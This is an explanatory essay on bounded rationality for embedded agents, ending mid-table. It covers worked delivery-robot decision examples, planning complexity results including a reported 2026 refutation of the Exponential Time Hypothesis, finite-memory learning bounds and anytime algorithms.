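# Practical reasoning with limited time and resources: why embedded agents settle for good enough

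## What an embedded agent is and how it can choose what to do

An embedded agent is a decision-maker that is part of the world it acts in. It is smaller than that world, which keeps changing while the agent computes. People, animals, companies and office robots are all embedded agents.

By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the classical theory of rational choice assumes an agent with complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve any resulting optimisation problem. A less demanding version replaces perfect foresight with probabilities. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected value. Optimising means choosing the action with the highest expected value among all those available.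 This version allows the agent to be ignorant of much about the world, but still assumes that the calculation takes no time or resources.

### Inside the world and outside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can model the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game.

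Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She has no separate function to feed inputs into, and her own choice is one more fact about the environment. She is also smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. In the usual account of learning from evidence, a reasoner starts with a large set of possible worlds and rules out those that the observations contradict. This account doesn't work for Emmy because she cannot store even one such world.

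Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer can run AIXI, so it would need more computing power than any environment it considers.

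Demski and Garrabrant give an embedded agent four properties: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts like those of everything around it. Much of their survey deals with the logical problems that self-reference causes, but the agent's size and material matter most for the question of what to do next. Time is not among the four properties, but an agent built from ordinary parts computes through physical events, which take time, and the rest of the world keeps changing in the meantime.

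A bigger computer would not turn Emmy into Alexei. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, modelled the agent as an automaton running inside an environment that can carry out any computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that all follow one local rule. They proved that such an agent is limited whatever its capacity, because it always deals with an infinite world that it observes only in part. Extra memory makes the agent larger, but the world still contains it. The proof does not settle whether these limits matter for a given task, and some tasks, such as a thermostat's, need very little capacity.

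### A delivery robot in a busy building

*1.6 Prototypical Applications*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, introduces a wheeled robot that carries packages, mail and coffee around an office. In an example with invented numbers, the robot is taking a cup of coffee to the lab and reaches a junction. The left corridor takes 20 seconds when it is clear and 80 when it is crowded. The right corridor is longer but always empty, and takes 40 seconds. The left corridor is normally crowded on one trip in four, but just after a meeting ends in the seminar room, it is crowded on three trips in four.

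A *state* describes the situation, including where the robot is, whether it has the coffee, and whether a meeting has just ended. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as minus 1 for every second that passes and plus 100 for a delivery. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "turn left, except after a meeting". *Value* is the total future reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in that state.

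At an ordinary moment, the left corridor takes 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35 seconds on average, so turning left has a value of 65 and turning right a value of 60. After a meeting, the left corridor's average rises to 65 seconds and the value of turning left drops to 35, while the value of turning right stays at 60. So the optimal policy, as quoted above, is to turn right after a meeting and left otherwise.

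States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action. artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes* gives the general equation for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big)$$

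Here *P* is the chance of landing in state *s′*, *R* is the immediate reward, and *V\** is the value of the best action available from there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot doesn't need a discount factor because its task ends at delivery.

The same chapter describes a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, which allows about 10^60 different policies. Value iteration finds the best policy without listing them all. It applies the equation to every square repeatedly until the values stop changing, and those values determine the best policy. The number of states is a more serious obstacle, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a building already produce more than a billion states.

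The choice is harder when the robot does not know which state it is in. It cannot see through the seminar-room door, so the task is *partially observable*, and the robot can rely only on its history of observations, actions and rewards. The best it can do is to assign a probability *p* that the meeting has ended. The left corridor then takes 35 + 30*p* seconds on average, and the robot should turn right once *p* exceeds one in six. This calculation is easy with one door, but according to artint.info's *1.5 Agent Design Space*, uncertainty from sensing probably adds more complexity to an agent's reasoning than anything else.

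Deliberation also takes time. *Deliberation* is the computation an agent does before it acts, and *time pressure* is how much the environment changes in the time the agent needs to decide. Suppose the robot stands at the junction for ten seconds at an ordinary moment and correctly concludes that left is better. It arrives after 45 seconds on average, later than if it had taken either corridor at once, and the meeting may have ended in the meantime. Stopping can also be unsafe, because people walking behind a robot may run into it if it stops suddenly (artint.info).

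### Three ways to choose at the junction

The robot could look up a stored answer. A *look-up table* pairs each listed situation with an action that a person or an earlier computation worked out. The entry for "junction, coffee, ordinary hours" is "left", so the robot turns left. Nearly all of the work happens before deployment, when somebody has to foresee the situations and find an answer for each. If the builders later put up a wall, the entry stays wrong until somebody changes it.

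With *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns from rewards which actions work well. From here on, the term means the model-free kind unless stated otherwise. The robot stores a value for each action and does no searching when it chooses. Suppose it has 65 for left and 60 for right, and after each trip it moves the estimate for the direction it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. One crowded trip with a reward of 20 lowers the left estimate to 60.5. A second lowers it to about 56, and the robot starts turning right. It does this without a map or any knowledge of meetings. But some coffee arrives late while it learns, and it must occasionally try the corridor that looks worse to find out whether the crowd has gone.

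*Planning* means using a model of the environment to compare possible sequences of actions before acting. The robot simulates the left route with and without a crowd, then compares the results with a simulation of the right route. If it hears that the left corridor is closed, it can use the news immediately, without building a new table or making a run of bad trips. Somebody must supply the model or the robot must learn it, and the robot must still do the computation for planning each time it chooses. Ten junctions in a row with two exits each give 1,024 routes. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020), which measured the trade-off between planning and learning, notes that the computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with the depth of the problem. Such a search also repeats much of its work, because it carries nothing over from one state to the next. Learning avoids this repetition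 by keeping solutions in memory.

Some variants need less computation. In *episodic control*, for example, the robot repeats the action sequence that led to the best outcome it remembers from this situation. The methods also overlap more than their names suggest, so what an agent does at the junction is a better guide to how it chooses than the name of its training method. Value iteration run overnight can fill a look-up table, in which case the planning is done before the robot has to choose. Conversely, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a type of neural network, the DRC agent, that plans at the moment of choice although nobody gave it an explicit world model or a search algorithm.

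A working robot will probably need to combine planning ahead with deciding on the spot, because it can plan its day in advance but can't predict whom it will meet in the corridor.

### Where the idea of good enough came from

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that organisms actually have. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 lines of play. Simon roughly estimated, from two positions, that he had to examine fewer than 100 lines when he looked for a good move instead of the best one. The estimate illustrates the idea more than it proves it. Choosing in this way is now called *satisficing*, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, the *aspiration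 level*, and then taking it. Simon's central argument for it was that an organism does not generally know how much time and effort further search would take, so it cannot work out the ideal amount of searching.

In *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1998) credits the British statistician I. J. Good with distinguishing Type 1 rationality, the ordinary ideal of maximising, from Type 2, which also maximises but takes into account the time and resources that deliberation uses.

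In the late 1980s researchers in artificial intelligence began to build such ideas into programs, and by 1989 they had held a symposium on the subject. Eric Horvitz in 1987, and Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy in 1988, worked on what became known as *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and give better answers the longer they run. An agent using one has to decide when to stop it, which is a case of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about whether and how to reason further. In the same years, Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack argued that a limited agent needs plans partly to spare itself further thought.

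In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object to Good's proposal because choosing the best course of deliberation also takes computation, and is often harder than the original decision. They also object to relying on programs that eventually find the right answer, since a chess program of that sort may take 10^50 times too long. They instead propose *bounded optimality*, the property of being the best program that can run on a given machine in a given environment. The designer then does the optimising instead of the agent. The robot at the junction just runs its program, and each turn need not be the best possible.

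Demski and Garrabrant introduced the name "embedded agency" in their essay, first released in 2018, which tries to identify what is missing from the theory of learning machines that pursue goals in the physical world. Others have since tried to fill the gap with mathematics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Simon's older idea of bounded rationality is now also applied to software built on language models. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) uses it as the theoretical basis for such agents, arguing that they must constantly choose how much computation, money and human attention to spend on a decision.

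### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to test is that an embedded agent should aim for timely, good-enough decisions rather than optimal ones. This is a claim about what such agents ought to do, not about whether they often fall short of the optimum, which nobody disputes.

Some philosophers think an agent's limits have no bearing on the standard it should meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates their case with consistent beliefs. A person with 140 independent beliefs could never check them all for consistency case by case, because there are about 1.4 × 10^42 ways for those beliefs to be true or false. (The article calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form fewer than ten thousand pairs.) The defence is that consistency may still be the ideal and better thinkers come closer to it, much as physics is useful even though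 it begins without friction. One reply is that physicists add friction later, while many theorists of ideal agents treat their first result as final. If the defence holds, "good enough" describes how limited agents fall short of the standard and is a poor goal.

Another worry is that the claim criticises decision theory for something it does not require. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, points out that the theory requires an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, not to calculate first. If calculating takes time or effort, the theory even seems to count against it, since taking the best option immediately is better than working it out first. This is little help to a robot that does not know which corridor is best, but it raises the question, still disputed, of whether satisficing is anything more than optimising that takes the time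 and effort of calculating into account.

The claim fails wherever an agent can find the best action while it is still the best action, as it can on the grid of 100 squares if nothing moves. The problem would be more serious if, under real time pressure, agents that kept searching did better than agents that stopped at a threshold, or if quick choices led to rare but very serious mistakes. The claim would be untestable if nobody could say beforehand what counts as good enough, because a standard chosen afterwards can fit any decision.

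## Why limits of computation and memory put the best action out of reach

A computer can solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states. This means that doubling the number of states multiplies the work by a roughly fixed factor, such as four or eight. So the robot on the grid of 100 squares can find its best policy, and it could do the same on a grid of 10,000 squares with little difficulty.

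But the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact about the building, so a method that takes time polynomial in the number of states takes time exponential in the number of facts. In 1997 Michael Littman proved that no method can avoid exponential time in general. If a planning problem is given as a compact description of the facts and of how actions change them, just determining whether any plan reaches the goal with a given probability can take exponential time.

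Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates exponential growth with a salad bar. Good ingredients can taste terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to check at one per second. At a billion per second, checking every salad would take 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (The paper mistakenly gives the last figure as 37 billion years.) A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time.

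The diner's search is long because the taste of one combination gives no information about the taste of the next. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of its parts, the diner could go along the bar once and take every ingredient with a positive score.

### Problems harder than a Markov decision process

Planning gets harder when the agent sees only part of the situation. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied partially observable problems with a time limit no longer than the number of states, and proved them PSPACE-complete. This means they are at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

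A robot that can't see its state needs an action for every sequence of observations that might arrive, while one that can see its state needs only one action for each state at each step. If the robot that can't see its state has two possible actions and receives one of two observations after each, a five-step plan contains 31 decisions, and there are about two billion such plans. For ten steps, there are 1,023 decisions and about 10^308 plans. A computer can evaluate the branches one at a time and reuse the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE, but nobody knows how to avoid exponential time in the worst case.

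When plans have no time limit, some of these problems have no algorithm that solves them. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every partially observable problem, whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks for a program that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. In planning, a longer plan may always do slightly better, and no general formula gives the length at which a search can safely stop.

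Discounting removes much of this obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the rewards after the first 917 steps add up to less than 0.01. A search to that depth would therefore find the best value to within 0.01. The search would be finite but would take far too long to run. Whether less exact answers are much easier to find is a separate question.

An agent that sees the whole state of a game may still lack the time to work out the best move. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, generalised to an *n* by *n* board, takes time exponential in *n*.

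Some of these theorems are stronger arguments about time than others. The results on generalised chess and compactly described planning problems need no unproved assumption, because mathematicians have shown that some problems require exponential time, and these two are as hard as any of them. Undecidability results need no unproved assumption either. PSPACE-completeness is weaker, because nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, though nearly everyone in the field expects that they do.

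### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Expectations of this kind can be wrong. In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted one that researchers had relied on for a quarter of a century.

It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the history. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, the conjecture that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. A stronger version, SETH, held that as the clauses get longer, no algorithm stays much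 faster than trying all 2^*n* assignments.

An OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves the problem for any fixed clause length *k*, with *m* clauses, in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent still grows with *n*, but it eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH ruled out. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

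Many other results assumed ETH or SETH. For example, ETH implies that finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest group of people who all know each other, takes time exponential in the number of people. That argument no longer holds. The conclusion may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes, but it needs a different argument to support it.

The new algorithm doesn't extend to every hard problem. For the travelling salesman problem, which a delivery robot faces when it needs the shortest route through many offices, the best known method still takes roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* stops. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm no longer saves time.

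The theorems about planning and chess never depended on ETH, so they still hold. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) reports that the larger question of whether P equals NP also remains open. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Generalised chess would remain exponentially hard even if P were proved equal to NP.

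The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not let machines decide any faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm starts to save work. The algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could hold an input of that size.

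### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Szeider's calculation shows the danger of reading theorems of this kind too literally, and the same danger applies to proofs that a problem is hard. Such a proof describes how the work grows for the hardest inputs as their size increases without limit. The robot has one building of fixed size, and the problem it faces on most mornings is probably not among the hardest.

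The chess theorem is about ever larger boards, so it gives no figure for the ordinary board of 64 squares. Nobody has worked out perfect play on that board, but chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without it.

The same gap appears with logical formulas. Programs that solve them in practice mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each dead end into a new clause so that the program doesn't repeat the mistake. These programs routinely handle large industrial problems, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the ETH algorithm will never beat them. Random formulas are often easy too. Almost every large random 3-SAT formula has a solution if it has well under about 4.3 clauses per variable, and almost none does if it has well over that, so a program can usually give the right answer from this ratio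 alone. The hardest random formulas are those with close to 4.3 clauses per variable.

Some large route-planning problems can also be solved exactly. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. A method that needs 2^n steps for n points could not have solved a problem of that size. Their program exploited the geometry of the particular problem, which a worst-case theorem cannot take into account.

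A class of problems can be intractable even if an agent can find the best action in the particular cases it faces. Stenseke concludes from results on planning, logic and learning that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if "perfect" means right in every possible case within a reasonable time, but a machine that falls short of that standard may still be right in the cases it faces.

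Fortnow goes further and writes that he is running out of real-world problems, other than codebreaking, that still need P to equal NP. That is a serious objection to resting the whole case for good-enough decisions on complexity theory. But a robot with ten seconds at a junction has far less time than a solver that can run overnight. Solvers also get stuck on some instances that look much like the ones they finish in a second, and often nobody can tell which in advance. For an agent with a deadline, that uncertainty may matter more than the average running time, because the agent can't count on an exact calculation finishing by the time it needs the answer.

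### An agent smaller than its world

Even with unlimited time, an agent would need a correct description of its problem, and an embedded agent has no room for a complete one. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that because the agent is part of its environment, a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include every detail of the agent. That self-model alone would be as big as the agent, leaving no room to model the rest of the environment.

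In practice, a robot doesn't need a complete self-model. A note that comparing two routes takes about ten seconds may be enough. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more serious difficulty. The true world is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider, so Bayesian reasoning loses several of the guarantees that make it attractive.

One of those guarantees limits how much worse a Bayesian agent predicts than someone who knew the truth from the beginning. Suppose the agent gives the true hypothesis a starting probability *w*, and we score its predictions by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total extra loss is then expected to be at most log(1/*w*). If *w* is one in a thousand, that is about ten bits, however long the agent goes on predicting. If the true hypothesis isn't on the agent's list, *w* is zero and the bound is infinite.

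If none of the hypotheses an agent considers is true, it can become almost certain of a false one, and more evidence won't correct the error. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities for a fair coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is about 80 on average. A surplus of 80 heads gives odds of more than 100 trillion to one for the 60% hypothesis. If the agent keeps watching, the surplus will eventually reverse, and the agent will become just as sure of the 40% hypothesis.

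Having only false hypotheses isn't always so harmful. When one is closer to the truth than the others, a Bayesian agent will usually settle on it, and the resulting action may be good. For example, a robot whose map leaves out the furniture can still choose the right corridor. A small model is adequate if the details it omits wouldn't have changed the decision.

#### The big world argument

The "big world hypothesis" in reinforcement learning is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the optimal value function or policy (Amii, 2023). Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented the hypothesis in a talk in March 2023, and he and Richard Sutton published the argument in 2024. Better hardware doesn't obviously close the gap between the agent and the world, because other agents use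 it too, and they are part of the world that the agent has to predict.

An agent that can't store the best policy may do better with a rough one that it keeps changing, which is called *tracking*. Suppose the left corridor alternates between 50 clear trips and 50 crowded ones, and the robot can't store the schedule. As before, left takes 20 seconds when clear and 80 when crowded, and right always takes 40. Always turning left averages 50 seconds and always turning right averages 40, so right is the best fixed choice. With one bit of memory, the robot can record whether the left corridor was clear on the last trip, which it can see as it passes. It turns left if the corridor was clear and right if not. It makes one mistake each time the corridor changes, and averages 30.6 seconds. A robot with the full schedule would average 30.

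In this example, the rule behind the crowds never changed, but the robot's memory was too small to store it, so the robot gained by continuing to adapt. This gain depends on the corridor changing slowly. If the corridor were clear or crowded at random on every trip, the stored bit would be useless, and the robot would average 45 seconds, which is worse than always turning right.

Lewandowski and colleagues put the argument in computational terms with their automaton, which is limited however large its capacity. To show that such an agent should never stop learning, they give it an objective called *interactivity*. This is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour from nothing, minus the length of the shortest program that generates it from the agent's past behaviour. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complicated but much more predictable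 given its past.

The paper proves that if an agent pursuing a practical version of this objective stops learning, it does less well than it could. The proof doesn't apply to the coffee robot, whose objective is to deliver coffee. The result is also nearly true by definition, because the practical version defines interactivity as the improvement in the agent's predictions that comes from continuing to learn, so an agent whose predictor stops changing automatically scores zero. The paper presents the link between interactivity and a general capability for adapting as a speculative thesis.

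In their experiment, they trained networks to produce a stream of actions that a simple predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Deep networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern, while deep linear networks did not collapse and improved as they grew. An agent that should keep adapting may therefore be unable to, even if it has plenty of capacity. The single bit in the corridor example avoided this problem, but it was also learning almost nothing.

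### What five memory states can learn about a coin

The robot at the seminar-room door has to rely on its history, which keeps growing. If it takes ten yes-or-no sensor readings a second, it collects 36,000 bits in an hour. It could easily store those bits, but it could not store a separate response for each of the 2^36000 possible histories of that length. Its response must depend on its internal state, and a state of *B* bits has only 2^*B* possible values. If two histories leave the robot in the same state, it responds to both in the same way, even if the best responses differ.

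Sometimes a summary keeps all the information relevant to a decision. For the robot's choice, the probability *p* that the meeting had ended was such a summary. But *p* is a real number, and recording it exactly can take more and more digits as the evidence accumulates.

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) calculates exactly how much accuracy an agent loses in a simple case when its memory is fixed. The agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, each equally likely at the start, and has to decide which. If it could count without limit, it would keep track of heads minus tails. Its chance of error would be about 16.4% after 23 tosses and about 2% after 101, and would keep falling towards zero.

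Now suppose that all the agent can keep from one toss to the next is a number from 1 to 5. A fixed rule gives the new number from the old number and the latest toss, and a second rule turns the number into a guess. For *m* memory states, the lowest long-run probability of error is

$$P^*=\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{\,m-1}}-1}{\gamma^{\,m-1}-1}$$

Here π₀ and π₁ are the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses, and γ measures how informative the observations can be. Each observation has a ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for heads and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 for tails, so γ is 2.25.

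With equal starting probabilities, the top line becomes γ^((*m*−1)/2) − 1. The bottom line is the same quantity multiplied by γ^((*m*−1)/2) + 1, so the formula reduces to

$$P^*=\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

For five states this is 1/(1 + 2.25²) = 1/6.0625, or about 16.5%. No fixed rule with five states can get below that, however many times the coin is tossed. An agent that could count would do better after 23 tosses.

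#### Why the limit can only be approached

In general, no rule reaches the limit exactly, but Hellman and Cover give a simple family of rules that come arbitrarily close. The coin example shows why.

The obvious rule is a counter from 1 to 5 that goes up one for heads and down one for tails, and stays put when it can't go further. The agent guesses 60% in states 4 and 5, guesses 40% in states 1 and 2, and picks at random in state 3. If the coin favours heads, each state is 1.5 times as likely in the long run as the one below it. The agent is then wrong 27.5% of the time, because the counter wastes evidence by spending too long in the middle states.

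The rule improves if the agent is less likely to leave the two end states. When the counter is at 5 and a tail arrives, it could move down with a probability of only 1/10, with state 1 treated the same way. The agent then spends most of its time at the ends, and the error falls to 18.6%. With a probability of 1/100, the error is 16.7%. But if the agent never leaves, it stays forever at whichever end it reaches first and, starting from the middle, is wrong 30.8% of the time. The error keeps falling as the chance of leaving shrinks towards zero but jumps at zero, so there is no best rule.

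Those better rules are also slower to respond to change. Suppose the counter is at 5 when somebody swaps the coin for one that favours tails. With a one-in-ten chance of leaving, the counter takes about 17 tosses on average to move, and with one in a hundred, about 167. Hellman and Cover's analysis assumes the coin never changes. An agent that has to notice changes would probably choose a less sticky counter and accept more errors.

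#### How much the limit matters

For this coin, a little more memory nearly eliminates the error. Nine states reduce the lower limit on error to 3.8%, and sixteen states, which fit in four bits, reduce it to about 0.2%. Weaker evidence requires much more memory. If the choice is between 51% heads and 49% heads, the error with sixteen states is still at least 35%.

A strong prior opinion can make a small memory useless. The formula applies only if the starting odds are no more lopsided than γ^(*m*−1) to one, which is 25.6 to one for five states. An agent that starts more than about 96% sure of one hypothesis cannot improve on that opinion with five states, so it does best to ignore the coin. With unlimited memory, the same agent would eventually learn the truth.

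Cover had shown earlier that four states are enough to get round this limit and push the error towards zero if the updating rule can change from one toss to the next. But such a rule depends on how many tosses have gone by, and keeping that count takes more and more memory. An agent could use the rule without storing the count itself if it had access to an external clock.

The sticky counter relied on chance to decide when to leave, and chance can partly substitute for memory. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that the memory saved can be arbitrarily large. For any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic rule with that many states does hardly better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right.

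Suppose a coin lands heads either once in a thousand tosses or once in a million, and a machine with only a few states has to work out which. A deterministic machine soon falls into a loop during a long run of tails, and then it can't distinguish a gap of hundreds from a gap of hundreds of thousands. A random machine can do better with just two states, "frequent" and "rare". It goes to "frequent" whenever the coin lands heads, and after each tail it goes back to "rare" with a probability of about one in 32,000. The next heads nearly always arrives before the machine goes back if heads are frequent, and after it goes back if they are rare. The machine is therefore wrong only about 3% of the time, even though it doesn't count tosses.

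The advantage looks smaller when memory is measured in bits. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any problem there is a fixed number of extra bits that lets a deterministic rule beat the best random one, however much memory the random rule has. In the example, about 15 bits are enough to count to 32,000. That is far more memory than a one-bit machine has but a negligible amount for a modern computer, so this kind of randomness matters most to very small agents.

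An agent that acts also has a harder task than an observer who only watches a coin. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, solved a version in which the agent chooses between two experiments without knowing which is which. The agent then has to use its memory to decide what to try next as well as what to believe. The robot at the junction faces a similar problem, since each trip gives it direct experience only of the corridor it takes.

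### Acting at random without a memory

In the extreme case, the agent has no memory and can base its action only on what it sees at that moment. If it could see the full state, it could still act optimally, because every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. When different states look the same to the agent, such a policy may not exist.

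A robot starts at one end of a short corridor with a charger in the middle. The two ends look identical, and if the robot moves the wrong way, it bumps into the wall and stays where it is. The policy "always go right" reaches the charger in one move from the left end but never from the right end, and "always go left" has the opposite problem. If the robot tosses a coin before each move, it reaches the charger from either end in two moves on average.

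Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan proved in 1994 that, among policies without memory, the best random one can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. Choosing at random can keep a robot from repeating the same mistake forever, though it gives the robot no information about where it is.

A robot with one bit of memory does better still. It can go right first, then left if it hits the wall, so it always arrives within two moves and takes 1.5 on average. So random action is a reasonable choice only for an agent that can't remember.

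Even for a robot without memory, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, as Littman proved in 1994. The policy may be a short list with one action for each thing the robot can see, but unless P equals NP, no method can find the best list in polynomial time for every problem.

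## How long to think before acting

An agent with a workable method and enough memory still has to decide how long to run the method. Like any other action, deliberation uses up time, and its only benefit is that the agent may act better afterwards.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time it has depends on the speed of the belt and how many other objects are waiting. A program that always needs four seconds is useless when the robot has only three, and leaves six seconds unused when it has ten.

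### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for programs that can use whatever time is available. An agent can pause and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead, and the algorithm's answers improve predictably the longer it runs.

A courier robot with many offices to visit can plan its tour by listing the offices in any order, trying random rearrangements and keeping each one that shortens the tour. Because it always has a complete tour ready, it can leave at any moment. Boddy and Dean studied such a robot and gathered statistics on how its planning performed, as Schut and Wooldridge (2002) explain in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*. Such statistics give an algorithm's *performance profile*, a curve of the expected quality of the answer against computing time.

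Suppose the first tour would take 500 seconds, and after *t* seconds of rearranging, it takes 300 + 200e^(−0.1*t*) seconds on average. To finish as early as possible, the robot should set off when another second of thought would save less than a second of travel. That happens after 30 seconds, when the tour is down to 310. The robot finishes after 340 seconds, compared with 500 if it had left at once. Another minute of rearranging would bring the tour very close to 300 seconds, but the robot would finish 50 seconds later.

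Some algorithms need to know their time limit in advance and may have no answer until it runs out. For example, a route planner might choose how detailed a map to use based on the time it has. An agent that doesn't know its limit can still use such a planner by running it for one second, then two, then four and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If something interrupts the agent just before the end of the eight-second run, nearly 15 seconds have passed and its best answer comes from the four-second run. Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, cites a proof that doubling is the most time-efficient schedule and never takes more than four times as long as a single run with the right limit.

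Several problems may also compete for the same processor. Dean and Boddy's method gives each slice of time to the problem whose answer is improving fastest. Suppose two objects on the belt have the same performance profile, with diminishing returns, and leave the robot's reach in four and six seconds. The robot should spend three seconds on each, starting with the one that leaves first. If the first object leaves in two seconds instead, the robot can spend only two seconds on it and has four for the second. Dividing the time is harder when one computation uses another's result, as when a route planner works from a map that the vision system is still improving. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems of controlling systems built from several anytime algorithms.

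### When another second costs more than it gains

The courier's rule is a special case of a general rule. An agent should stop thinking when the expected gain from thinking a little longer falls below the loss from the delay.

Suppose an agent's first guess is worth 0 and a perfect answer is worth 1. After *t* seconds of thought its answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* measures how fast it thinks. If each second of delay costs *c*, the net value of acting at time *t* is

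$$N(t)=1-e^{-kt}-ct$$

Thought adds value at a rate of *k*e^(−*kt*) per second, which falls as the answer improves. The agent should stop when this rate equals *c*, so the best stopping time is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}$$

With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05, the agent should stop after 4.6 seconds. If it thinks for ten seconds, its answer is better but the delay makes the overall result worse, and by 20 seconds the delay cancels the entire gain from thinking. The table compares this agent with one that thinks ten times faster.

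| Speed of thought | Thinking time | Quality of answer | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 4.6 s | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
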